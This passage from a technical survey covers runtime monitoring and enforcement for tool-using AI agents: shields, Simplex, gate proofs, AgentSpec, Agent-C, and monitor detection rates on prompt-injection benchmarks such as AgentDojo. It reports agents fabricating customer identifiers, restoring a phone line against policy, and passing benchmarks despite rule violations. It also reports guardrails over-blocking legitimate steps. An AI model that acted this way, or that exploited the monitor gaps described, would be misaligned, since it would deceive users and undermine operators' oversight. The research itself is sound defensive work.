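AgenticRV implements blocking and replacement, and its interface can support the other responses. A replacement action needs its own check, because the verdict on the original action doesn't cover it. When a hook only observes actions, compensation is often the only response left, but it doesn't work for every action. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, but a leaked report can't be made secret again once someone has read it.

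### Which properties stopping a run can enforce

Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor whose only power is to stop the run can enforce only safety properties. Suppose such a monitor stops every forbidden run and never stops an allowed one. It decides from the finite trace so far, including the action it is holding, so when it stops one run, it would also stop every other run that begins with the same trace. None of those runs can be allowed, so the trace is a bad prefix. Every forbidden run therefore has a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property.

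P1 passes this test, but P2 fails because no finite trace rules out a later delivery. Stopping a robot that is carrying a box would only prevent the delivery. Xiao and colleagues' gate leaves such a contract open while the required response is still possible, and reports a failure only if the session ends without it.

Blocking actions also cannot enforce some safety properties. If P3 has a limit of ten minutes, the robot can violate it just by letting the time run out, and blocking its actions does not prevent that. Enforcing P3 would take a component that can do more than stop the robot, such as a porter who fetches the box after eight minutes.

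### Shields that plan ahead

Blocking the last step before a violation can also come too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge. The paper's solution is a shield, a component that lets the agent choose only actions after which it can still satisfy the safety property.

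The shield is computed in advance by treating the run as a game. In each round the environment makes a move and the agent replies, and the agent loses if the game reaches a forbidden state. The standard algorithm starts with all the permitted states. It removes any state in which the environment can make a move after which every reply leads to a forbidden or removed state, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game inside this region.

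Suppose the delivery robot must never run out of charge away from its charger. Each step uses one unit of charge, whether the robot moves or waits, and a bed may block the corridor for one step per trip. If the robot is three steps from the charger with five units left, it can get back even if a bed delays it. If it moves one step further away, it will have four units left for a four-step return, and a bed would leave it one step short. The shield therefore blocks the move, although a monitor that only checks for a flat battery would not flag it. The shield would allow the move if the robot had six units before making it.

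A shield can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or come after it and replace only unsafe choices. In both cases, the guarantee depends on the model of the environment and not on how the agent chooses, so it covers even a neural network that nobody can interpret. Alshiekh and colleagues accept a coarse model, as long as it includes everything the real environment might do. If the model leaves out the possibility that two beds block the corridor on one trip, the robot's battery may still run flat.

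A more cautious model makes the shield stricter. If the model allows the door controller to ignore requests forever, the robot can be sure of meeting the deadline in P3 only by never picking up a box, so the shield would forbid every pickup. P1 doesn't need this kind of planning, because the robot can always comply by staying where it is.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the simple one could still take over and keep the system safe.

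For the delivery robot, the complex controller could be the learned navigator and the simple one a program that brakes. Travelling at 2 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the robot can cover another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the module has to switch to the simple controller as soon as it finds less than 2.2 metres of clear floor ahead. This assumes the obstacle stands still and the robot does not speed up between checks.

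Simplex and shields must both intervene while a safe course of action remains. A shield may correct one action and leave the navigator in control, whereas Simplex hands control to the backup for a time. The backup is useful only if it leads to a safe state. For example, braking is safe in an empty corridor but not in front of a fire exit during an evacuation.

### When blocking amounts to prevention

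Ferrando states exactly what has to be true for a gate to prevent all violations. Let L be the set of allowed sequences of completed effects. L contains the empty sequence, and whenever it contains a sequence it also contains every beginning of that sequence. Let u be the effects completed so far and x the effect that the software is holding. The gate has to decide whether ux, the old sequence with x added, is in L. The argument makes four assumptions:

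1. Every effect passes through a point where the software can hold it.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks x against the effects that have really occurred.
3. A mandatory monitor, for whose verdict the software waits, rejects every x for which ux is not in L.
4. A rejection or a failure stops the release, and the software that carries out the block does so correctly.

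The proof is by induction on the number of completed effects. At the start u is empty, so it is in L. If the gate blocks x, u does not change. If the gate releases x, ux is in L by assumptions 3 and 4. The sequence of completed effects therefore stays in L after every step.

The proof is easy because it relies on strong assumptions, each of which can fail in an ordinary hospital. If someone props door 9 open with a chair, the lock no longer controls whether the robot gets through. Two robots can each check the lift, find it empty, and then both enter. If the monitor's view omits the door number, the sufficiency condition fails and the monitor can accept the wrong grant. A power cut can release the lock. Ferrando's argument also covers only allowing and blocking actions, so a system that substitutes actions needs a further argument.

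### Attempts and completed effects

Suppose the lock holds at event 5, so the robot tries to enter door 9 but does not get in. The rest of the run then depends on how the monitor treats the attempt.

If an action counts as a violation, the monitor never leaves the violation state. Ferrando calls such a monitor absorbing. A policy that blocks on every "violated" verdict will then refuse everything the robot does next, even a proper request for access. That may be the right reaction to an intruder, but a refusal doesn't show that the later action is unsafe.

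The alternative is a gate that judges only the current request in light of the relevant history. Havelund and Roşu's past-time program does this if engineers leave out the extra bit that remembers an earlier failure. The two designs lead to different runs:

| Event | Absorbing monitor | Gate on the current request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 attempt to enter door 9 | blocked | blocked |
| 6 request(door9) | blocked | allowed |
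| 7 grant(door9) | never happens | happens |
| 8 enter(door9) | never happens | allowed |
| 9 deliver(box) | never happens | allowed |

The attempt stays in the audit record in both cases. Ferrando warns that resetting a monitor can erase history that still matters. Here, resetting the absorbing monitor after each refusal would delete the grant for door 7.

A monitor that confuses attempts with effects can also block legitimate actions. Suppose each grant covers one entry, and a second monitor stops an authorised entry because a patient is standing in the doorway. If the first monitor records the attempt as an entry, it treats the grant as used, and the robot has to request a new one before it can enter.

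The gate still cannot prevent a violation of P3, because it can block a forbidden action but can't make a required one happen in time. The delivery now comes eight events after the pickup, which exceeds the limit of six.

### Two monitors on one workflow

Ferrando used two monitors to test enforcement on the incident-response agent. Reelay enforces the rule about recent approvals and checkpoints and relies on a true-or-false label for whether a report contains a secret. The report monitor reads the report's destination and text but has no information about approvals. The test ran seven scripted paths, which led to 34 decisions.

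| Monitors in use | Safe requests blocked, out of 28 | Unsafe requests carried out, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 6 |
| Reelay without the report monitor | 0 | 2 |
| The report monitor without Reelay | 0 | 2 |
| Reelay and the report monitor | 0 | 0 |

On its own, Reelay missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor by itself missed the repairs with a missing or outdated approval. After a refusal, the gate still let later valid requests through, as designed.

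Ferrando scripted the paths, as in his test with the missing incident identity, so the zeros don't estimate how safe a real agent would be. In four further runs, the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 chose the actions. The monitor allowed the safe run and blocked the intended request in each of the other three. These runs show that the parts work together, but four are too few to establish a rate.

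The added delay was small. A guarded tool call took about 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. Blocking a call was 0.14 milliseconds faster than allowing it because the tool did not run. Like Ferrando's other timings, these exclude the monitors' own computation.

### AgentSpec: rules with a built-in reaction

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets the writer of a rule choose among four reactions when the rule's conditions hold: stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action, or report the problem to the language model so that it can plan again. One rule asks the user before the agent transfers money to anyone outside the family. Another lets a household robot water plants but stops it from pouring water onto a laptop or anything else not listed as safe to wet. For a self-driving car, a predefined action increases the following and overtaking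 distances when another vehicle comes within ten metres.

The rules were tested on three kinds of agent, including household robots and self-driving cars. Without the rules, the robots carried out as many as 79% of the hazardous instructions in one category. With the rules, they carried out none in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks they completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a measure of over-blocking. The cars obeyed the law in all eight scenarios.

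In the tests on programming agents, much depended on the person asked to approve flagged programs. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instructions requested. Without those, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let about one in six run because they judged them harmless, whereas automatic blocking would have stopped these too.

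The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested them on, so the results give little evidence of how the rules would handle unfamiliar risks. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples and tested those rules on other cases. For household robots, 96% of what the generated rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. For cars, the generated rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

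### Agent-C: checking a tool call while the model writes it

Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the language model is still generating the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses policies such as "before reading an order, the agent must have identified the customer who owns it". Agent-C translates the policy and the trace into logical formulas. When the model has written a complete call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and runs Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. If some continuation of the trace would satisfy the policy, the call goes ahead. If Z3 finds none, or cannot decide, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

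With open models, Agent-C can back up to the start of the call and make the rejected choice less likely. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C resends the whole prompt to their models. After a fixed number of failures, it issues a harmless call that only records an error. Policies can also refer to the company's database, for example to check that a refund goes to the original payment method.

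Agent-C requires only that at least one acceptable continuation exists, whereas a shield requires the agent to have a safe response to everything the environment might do. For example, under a policy that every opened file must later be closed, Agent-C would let the agent open a file even if the tool for closing files was about to fail.

Kamath and colleagues compared four set-ups on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge each call against the written policy. With the open model Qwen3-32B on the 115 retail tasks, the results were:

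| Set-up | Runs that conformed to the policy | Tasks completed in conformity |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

DynaGuard made more runs conform but cut the number of properly completed tasks by more than half, probably because it blocked legitimate steps. On the airline tasks with the same model, the agent completed slightly more tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). AgentSpec's results also depend on the rules Kamath and colleagues wrote for it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the retail tasks, Agent-C raised properly completed tasks from 76.5% to 80.5%. On 17 adversarial retail tasks, in which a user tried to make the agent break the policy, Agent-C reduced the share of runs ending in the harmful result from 29.4% to zero. Across all the ordinary tasks, Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds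 per task with Agent-C and 333 without a guardrail.

### What "100% conformance" is conformance to

Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that complies with the formal specification still complies after any call that Agent-C releases. The theorem therefore guarantees a score of 100% against that specification, as long as the software works correctly. The experiment tests the software and measures how much enforcement reduces task completion, but it does not independently test whether the specification captures the policy.

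Some actions require the user's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the consent in the trace. If the agent called this tool when the user had not agreed, the trace would still comply, unless another rule compared the call with the user's message. P1 would have the same weakness if the robot could write its own grants.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the written policy into a specification. It differed from the researchers' version and included extra checks, but conformance was again 100%. Agent-C would enforce a mistaken specification just as reliably, so this result doesn't show that the specification was right. The increase in completed tasks is stronger evidence that the researchers' rules were sensible, because τ-bench separately checks whether the agent achieved what the user wanted.

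### Late verdicts and simultaneous actions

A verdict that arrives after an action can support an alarm or a compensation but cannot prevent the action. AgenticRV sets a deadline for each monitor and does not let a late answer change a decision. A robot at a closed door can wait several seconds for a language model's judgement, but a car cannot, so a slow monitor on a car needs a fast default, such as a Simplex backup.

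A monitor that checks each action correctly and on time can still allow simultaneous actions that together break a rule. Suppose an agent may spend up to 100 euros a day, has spent nothing yet, and submits two payments of 60 euros at once. Both checks run before either payment is made, so both payments pass and the total is 120 euros. Recording the events in the right order does not prevent this. The software has to either check and release each payment in one indivisible step, or reserve 60 euros when it approves the first payment. Ferrando's experiments avoid the problem by sending requests one at a time.

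### What agents do after a refusal

Blocking is most useful if the agent then finds an acceptable way to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two small open models on τ-bench, in 2,970 runs with and without a verifier. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. It could reject a proposed action and explain why, and the agent could then revise the action. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, which makes it fail-open.

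In one successful case, the agent tried to change a flight before checking who the customer was. The verifier named the missing step, and the agent asked for identification and completed the task. Such recoveries were rare. Only 28 runs reached three consecutive rejections, and one of those succeeded. The verifier gave the same reason all three times, so further attempts would probably not have helped. Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

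Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94% of the larger model's forbidden proposals in the retail tasks. Yet that model completed only 0.6% of the tasks safely, and another 20.9% with a violation. The 28 forced acceptances are too few to account for these violations, so the verifier must have passed many forbidden actions. The 94% figure may cover only some kinds of forbidden action. Most violations involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it.

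These results don't show that blocking made the agents less safe, because the share of tasks completed safely was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it comes from a single, unreplicated study. Agent-C's higher completion rates on the same benchmark suggest that exact checks and more capable models can help agents complete tasks despite refusals, although the two studies differ too much to compare directly.

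Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to check that every identifier in a call appeared in an earlier tool result. This resembles the known-payee rule and would catch an invented customer number. A refusal that names the missing step can help the agent recover, as it did with the flight. But the agent can also learn from the refusal what evidence to invent, so the gate must not rely on the agent's claims.

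## How monitors perform on recorded runs of language-model agents

Anyone who plans to install a gate needs to know how often its monitor would flag harmful runs and how often it would flag harmless ones. One can measure both rates on recorded runs without starting an agent. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues replayed recordings from three published benchmarks and compared the resulting alarms with the benchmarks' labels.

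### Three benchmarks and five rules

- AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads, such as emails, and records whether the agent carried them out. The main analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 6,680 attacked runs and 123 benign ones. The attack succeeded in 1,931 runs.
- STAC contains 483 multi-step attacks and no benign runs.
- R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, 301 labelled unsafe and 270 labelled safe.

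Each of the five rules forbids one type of action unless an approval came earlier in the run. The types are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data to others, and changing settings or operating a device. The rules are MFOTL formulas for the monitor MonPoly.

A conversion program turns tool calls into events by matching keywords in each tool's name. A name containing "delete" counts as a destructive action, one containing "send_email" as an export, and one containing "confirm" as an approval. For these rules the program drops the calls' arguments, so an approval for one payment would also count as approval for a different payment later in the run.

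The program classifies tools crudely, by looking for keywords in their names. Its classifications exactly matched those Kekatos and colleagues made by hand for 47 of 54 tool names. In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The keyword list counts tool names containing "grant" as approvals, and none of the five rules flagged the record. A rule written for this case did flag it.

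The classification also affects the results. Across the four versions the researchers tried, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and alarms on benign runs from 26.0% to 43.9%. Correcting the keyword errors described earlier had already raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered alarms on benign runs from 31.7% to 29.3%.

### What the rules flagged

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share | 95% interval |
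|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% | 68.0–72.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% | 22.0–37.8% |
| STAC, attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% | 67.7–75.7% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% | 19.1–28.7% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% | 12.4–21.2% |

Kekatos and colleagues state Wilson intervals for STAC and for the benign AgentDojo runs. The other intervals are calculated from their counts with the same formula. The benign firing rate (the share of harmless runs that set off an alarm) has the widest interval because AgentDojo has so few benign runs. The interval for the successful attacks is probably too narrow, because AgentDojo builds its attacked runs by combining a limited number of tasks with different attacks, so they are not 1,931 independent tests.

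The STAC figure is reported without the rate at which the monitor flags benign runs, and a monitor that flagged every run would score 100%. On R-Judge, the rules barely separate unsafe records from safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe records in R-Judge are harmful because of what the agent wrote, such as misinformation or private details, which the type of tool call doesn't reveal.

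Results also varied widely around the averages, depending on the setting. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because attackers and customers both want to move money. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. Across 22 models, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and the share of benign runs flagged ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%.

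On AgentDojo, an alarm came before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. A gate that holds each call could have acted in time in both cases. But the study counts a run as detected if any rule fires at any point, so a legitimate step in the user's task may have triggered some of the early alarms.

### Why the rules only recognised risky actions

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the five rules flagged every action of a listed type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword filter would have reached the same verdicts, and they recommend using these rules to select runs for human review, not to block actions.

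The three benchmarks also record only the order of calls, so they can't test rules with time limits, such as the one about consent within 24 hours.

### Asking where the payee came from

The banking recordings contain one useful piece of history, the account data the agent looked up before paying. Kekatos and colleagues used it to replace the general rule about money with the known-payee rule. They made a similar change for emails in AgentDojo's office tasks, requiring that the recipient had appeared in the user's contacts or calendar.

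| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any unapproved payment | 79.2% (75.7–82.3%) | 44.0% (26.7–62.9%) |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% (66.1–73.6%) | 24.0% (11.5–43.4%) |
| Office: any unapproved export | 42.5% (38.3–46.8%) | 15.2% (7.6–28.2%) |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% (35.1–43.5%) | 10.9% (4.7–23.0%) |

These figures are for single rules, which is why the banking rate of 44.0% is lower than the 79.2% for all five rules together.

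The fall from 44.0% to 24.0% represents only five of 25 benign banking runs. Pooling 700 benign banking runs from many models gives a more reliable estimate. In that pool, the known-payee rule removed 75 alarms, which lowered the alarm rate by about 11 percentage points. The reduction is reported as highly statistically significant, but its size is more informative, because the known-payee rule flags only a subset of what the general rule flags and so could not have added alarms.

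The improvement is smaller for a whole set of rules, because a run that no longer breaks one rule may still break another. Across all pooled AgentDojo runs, using both refined rules reduced the share of benign runs flagged from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection barely changed (69.9% to 69.4%).

The history such a rule relies on can be corrupted, but linking data to the lookup that returned it closed the gap the researchers tested.

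### How many alarms would be real

AgentDojo contains far more attacks than an ordinary workplace would, so its rates don't directly show what share of alarms would be real. Assume that 1% of runs are successful attacks and the rest are harmless. The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate from the study. In 10,000 runs, the five rules would then produce:

- about 70 true alarms (70.1% of 100 attacks)
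- about 2,900 false alarms (29.3% of 9,900 harmless runs)
- about 30 missed attacks.

Only one alarm in 42 would be real. Because the benign firing rate is uncertain, there could be about 2,200 to 3,700 false alarms. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need roughly 100 hours to check them all, and would probably stop taking them seriously long before finishing.

The known-payee rule does better, but most of its alarms would still be false. At its banking rates, the same 10,000 runs would produce 70 true alarms and about 2,400 false ones. For half of its alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the rule would have to fire on only about 0.7% of benign runs.

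### Approvals need a user who can answer

A fault in the conversion program could have caused the missing approvals, so Kekatos and colleagues also searched the users' messages. The researchers included τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
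| Runs with an approval before the action | 0 | 3 (0.6%) | 1,039 (52.5%) |

AgentDojo's users send only one message, so even a better search would find no approvals there. STAC's users send several messages, and 39 runs contain words that grant permission, but in only three of them do these words come before the harmful step. In τ-bench, users gave all 1,039 approvals in reply to messages in which the agent made no tool call, which suggests that they were responding to proposals.

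None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a program that checks only tool names would have missed all 1,039 approvals. Any monitor that relied on it would have flagged legitimate changes as unapproved. The search finds words of permission but does not establish that they refer to the action that followed. About 1,756 τ-bench runs contain a change to data, and the search found no approval in about 41% of them. In those runs, either the agent broke the policy or the user agreed in words that the search missed.

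τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the field needs a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

### Twelve fields for each event

They also propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

| Fields | What they record |
|---|---|
| timestamp, session_id | When the event happened, and in which session |
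| actor, tool, action | Who acted, with which tool, and what type of action it was |
| object, recipient | What the action affected, and who received it |
| source, trust_domain | Where the data came from, and whether that origin is trusted |
| approval_id | Which approval covers the action |
| state_before, state_after | What was true before and after the action |

The three benchmarks already record tools and actions, and some of their runs also identify objects and recipients. 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of STAC runs include a recipient. None of the benchmarks records clock times, approval identifiers, session identifiers, states or trust domains. Most of this information would be easy to add, because the software running the benchmark has it when the agent calls a tool.

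The format of the conversation matters as much as the format of the log, because a field for approvals stays empty if users have no chance to approve anything. The schema has no field for an agent's beliefs or goals, so it is more useful for checking an agent's behavior than for explaining it.

### Contracts written for the benchmark

Xiao and colleagues replayed recordings from two of the same benchmarks against their LTLf contracts, with very different results.

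| Benchmark | Five general rules | Contracts written for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 70.1% of successful attacks, 29.3% of benign runs | About 71% of successful attacks, 0.8% false positives |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of unsafe records, 16.3% of safe ones | 87.0% of unsafe records, about 3% of safe ones |

The AgentDojo figures for the contracts combine results from 22 models, while those for the general rules are for GPT-4o. The 71% is calculated from the drop in the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the 3% from the contracts' reported precision of 97.0% on R-Judge. If 1% of runs are attacks, as assumed, the contracts would raise about 71 true alarms and 79 false ones in 10,000 runs at their AgentDojo rates.

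However, Xiao and colleagues gave their monitor information that a monitor in real use would lack. Their AgentDojo contracts block an action if its target appeared in a tool's output, was not named by the user, and is not on a list of legitimate targets for the task. That list comes partly from the benchmark's record of what each task should change. Without it, the account number on an invoice that the user wants paid could look the same as one planted by an attacker. The low false-positive rate is therefore unlikely to hold at a bank without such a list. A second set of contracts, derived from recordings of the attacks, reduced the attackers' success rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks.

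The contracts also missed some attacks that no list would catch. In 82% of the missed cases, the agent made no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted certain text in the agent's reply.

Kekatos and colleagues took their low detection rate on R-Judge as a sign that any monitor of tool calls could achieve little. The contracts scored 87.0%, which suggests that the five rules were a large part of the reason for the low rate. But Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, so their result doesn't show how the contracts would handle risks not on that list.

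On replayed runs from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, the contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. For 19 of the 23 models tested, they flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs. Giving the monitor the correct value of its most influential proposition raised detection only from 75.1% to 75.4%. Most of the misses therefore came from requirements that no contract covered, rather than from errors in reading the log.

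### Successful runs that break the policy

Replay can also test whether agents follow the rules when they complete their tasks. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, checked 456 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The 20 temporal rules came from the written policy and a troubleshooting guide, and a person reviewed them.

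τ²-bench passed 225 of the runs. Of these, 160 (71%) broke at least one rule, even without counting a formatting rule that the agent broke in nearly every run. In one of them, the agent looked up a suspended phone line and read that its contract had ended. It collected an overdue payment, restored the line against the policy and handed the customer to a human. τ²-bench gave it full marks because the task required only the handover. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark passed 22 of those 30.

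The 71% figure needs some caution because four of the rules depend on information about the fault that the checker had but the agent did not. These four rules account for 307 of the 540 violations, and an agent could break one without knowing that it applied.

Rules about events can also miss a bad decision. In another run, the agent checked a customer's data usage twice, found 8.7 of 15 gigabytes used, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them a top-up. This complied with the rule "check usage before selling a top-up". Huang caught it with a separate check of whether the agent's own readings supported its action. That check flagged 117 runs, including 71 that had passed the benchmark.

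All the methods together, including the benchmark's own score, flagged 407 of the 456 runs. Huang stresses that the other 49 are not proven compliant, because each method detects only the failures it was designed for. The agent never broke the rule of making at most one tool call per message, but this does not rule out violations in future runs. If the 456 runs were independent, the agent's true violation rate would be below 0.66% with 95% confidence. But the runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and counting tasks instead of runs raises the bound to 2.6%.

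Two other studies of τ²-bench found similar gaps between outcomes and compliance. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions. AgentPex marked down an airline run that had received full marks on the benchmark, partly because the agent never checked that its changes had taken effect. Xiao and colleagues report that AgentPex found violations in 83% of the Claude runs with full marks.

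In Xiao and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 succeeded on all four attempts at 25–60% of the tasks, depending on the subject area, but it completed none of them four times without a violation. When they left out one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, the share of tasks with four violation-free successes rose from zero to between 19% and 59%.

*AgentLTL* used artificial tasks. A program carries out each procedure with simple arithmetic tools and derives the constraints from that reference run. This makes the constraints exact, whereas in a real service experts would have to write them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its runs but met only 15.3% of the constraints on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedures better, with an average compliance score of 0.87 out of 1, but answered only 43.3% of the tasks correctly.

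### Using a language model to read the record

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, had language models check 900 recorded runs against policies written in plain English rather than as formal rules. One model, given no policies, writes a factual account of each run. A second model uses only that account to judge whether the run complied with each policy, so an organisation can check old runs against a new policy without rereading them in full. For eight policies on long runs, this used about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the full runs.

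On policies that combine several facts, such as "no email to anyone the user did not mention", the second model scored a violating run as more suspicious than a compliant one about 78% of the time. When it read the full runs, it did so 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers used scripts that read the tool log to get the correct answers for nearly all these policies. A script or formal monitor can check such policies exactly, so there is no need to rely on a model's estimate. Models are more useful for policies about what a message means, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that the written accounts could omit the relevant message text and evidence buried in long tool outputs.

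## Explaining an action from the trace of a symbolic agent

Hospital staff can learn from a monitor's verdict that the delivery robot broke a rule, but not why it took any particular step. If a nurse finds the robot waiting at door 7 and asks why, a program can answer from the trace and the plan library, which is the agent's full set of plans. The trace shows that the robot requested door 7 while pursuing the goal of supplying ward 3. The plan library shows that the plan it followed applies only if the box is in the storeroom, and the recorded beliefs show whether the robot believed this. If another plan was applicable, such as calling a porter, the robot's choice may also reflect a preference.

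This works for the request at event 2 but not for the entry through door 9 at event 5. The learned navigator chose that entry, so no plan contains it, and explaining learned choices requires other methods.

### Goal-plan trees

*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives exact rules for collecting the goals, beliefs and preferences behind an action. Research has found that people use the same three kinds of factor when they explain their own choices.

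The rules work on a goal-plan tree, which places each goal above the steps or options for achieving it, with actions at the ends of the branches. The example, from Winikoff's earlier work with other researchers, is an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee (in sequence), if a staff card is available
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
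      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if one is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Get office coffee (in sequence), if Ann is in her office
    - Go to the office, get a pod, get the coffee
  - Get shop coffee (in sequence), if the agent has money
    - Go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

Some goals require all their children, either in sequence or in any order. Others require only one, chosen in one of three ways. In a free choice, the agent may take any option whose condition holds. In an ordered choice, it must take the first such option. In an exclusive choice, only one condition can hold at a time, so the agent has nothing to decide.

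To answer "why did you do X?", the program collects four groups of factors:

1. **Goals.** It takes every goal above X except the choice nodes, because "get kitchen coffee" is more informative than "get coffee".
2. **Beliefs that made X possible.** These are the conditions on X and on the goals above it, and the preconditions of X and of the actions before it. The program leaves out any precondition that an earlier step brought about. Getting coffee at the shop requires being there, for example, but going to the shop already ensured that.
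3. **Beliefs that ruled out other options.** At each free choice above X, the program takes the failed condition of every unavailable option. At an ordered choice it considers only the options ahead of the chosen one, and at an exclusive choice it adds nothing.
4. **Preferences.** At each free choice, the program records that the agent preferred the option it took to every other available option. Winikoff calls these factors "valuings".

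### From six factors to two

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. The question "why did you get your own card?" then has six factors in its answer. A contrastive question, "why did you get your own card rather than a colleague's?", has two:

| Factor | Why the rules collect it | Kept in the contrastive answer? |
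|---|---|---|
| Goal: get kitchen coffee | A goal above the action | No |
| Belief: the agent has its own card | A condition on the action | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card is available | A condition on a goal above the action | No |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | It ruled out office coffee | No |
| Preference: own card over a colleague's | Both cards were available | Yes |
| Preference: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Both were available | No |

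The alternative in such a question is called the foil, and the contrastive rules use it to filter the full answer. They remove any goal that lies above both actions, along with its conditions, because it cannot explain the difference between them. They also remove choices made higher in the tree than the point where the paths to the two actions split, which here is "get a staff card". The preconditions of earlier actions are dropped too. Winikoff argues that asking about this action implies that the earlier ones were as expected.

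How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the question is "why did you get your own card rather than go to the shop?", the two actions diverge at the top of the tree, and the same rules keep all six factors. One of them is Ann's absence, which is irrelevant to a choice between the kitchen and the shop. The rules keep it because, at a free choice, they apply regardless of whether an excluded option is the one the user asked about.

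People often don't state the foil. The program then considers every valid foil, meaning an action that could have come first if the agent had chosen differently at some point, and merges the answers. For the agent's own card, the valid foils include going to the shop, so the merged answer again has six factors, and a person gets the short answer only by naming the right alternative.

Readers should treat the preferences with caution because the program infers them from the choice itself. The explanation "It preferred its own card" may add nothing to the fact that the agent took its own card, and it would be false for an agent that takes the first applicable plan in its file. An engineer should model that agent's decisions as ordered choices, for which the rules report no preference. If the tree also included the costs and benefits of each option, the answer could give a reason for the preference,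 such as the kitchen's coffee being free.

### AgentSpeaX: explaining what happened at a particular time

The rules don't account for time, which causes problems when an agent repeats plans or actions. For example, when the cleaning robot finds no garbage on a square, its plan is to move to the next square and check again. The plan calls itself, so a tree of the robot's goals would never end. The robot also performs the same action many times, for reasons that vary with what it finds.

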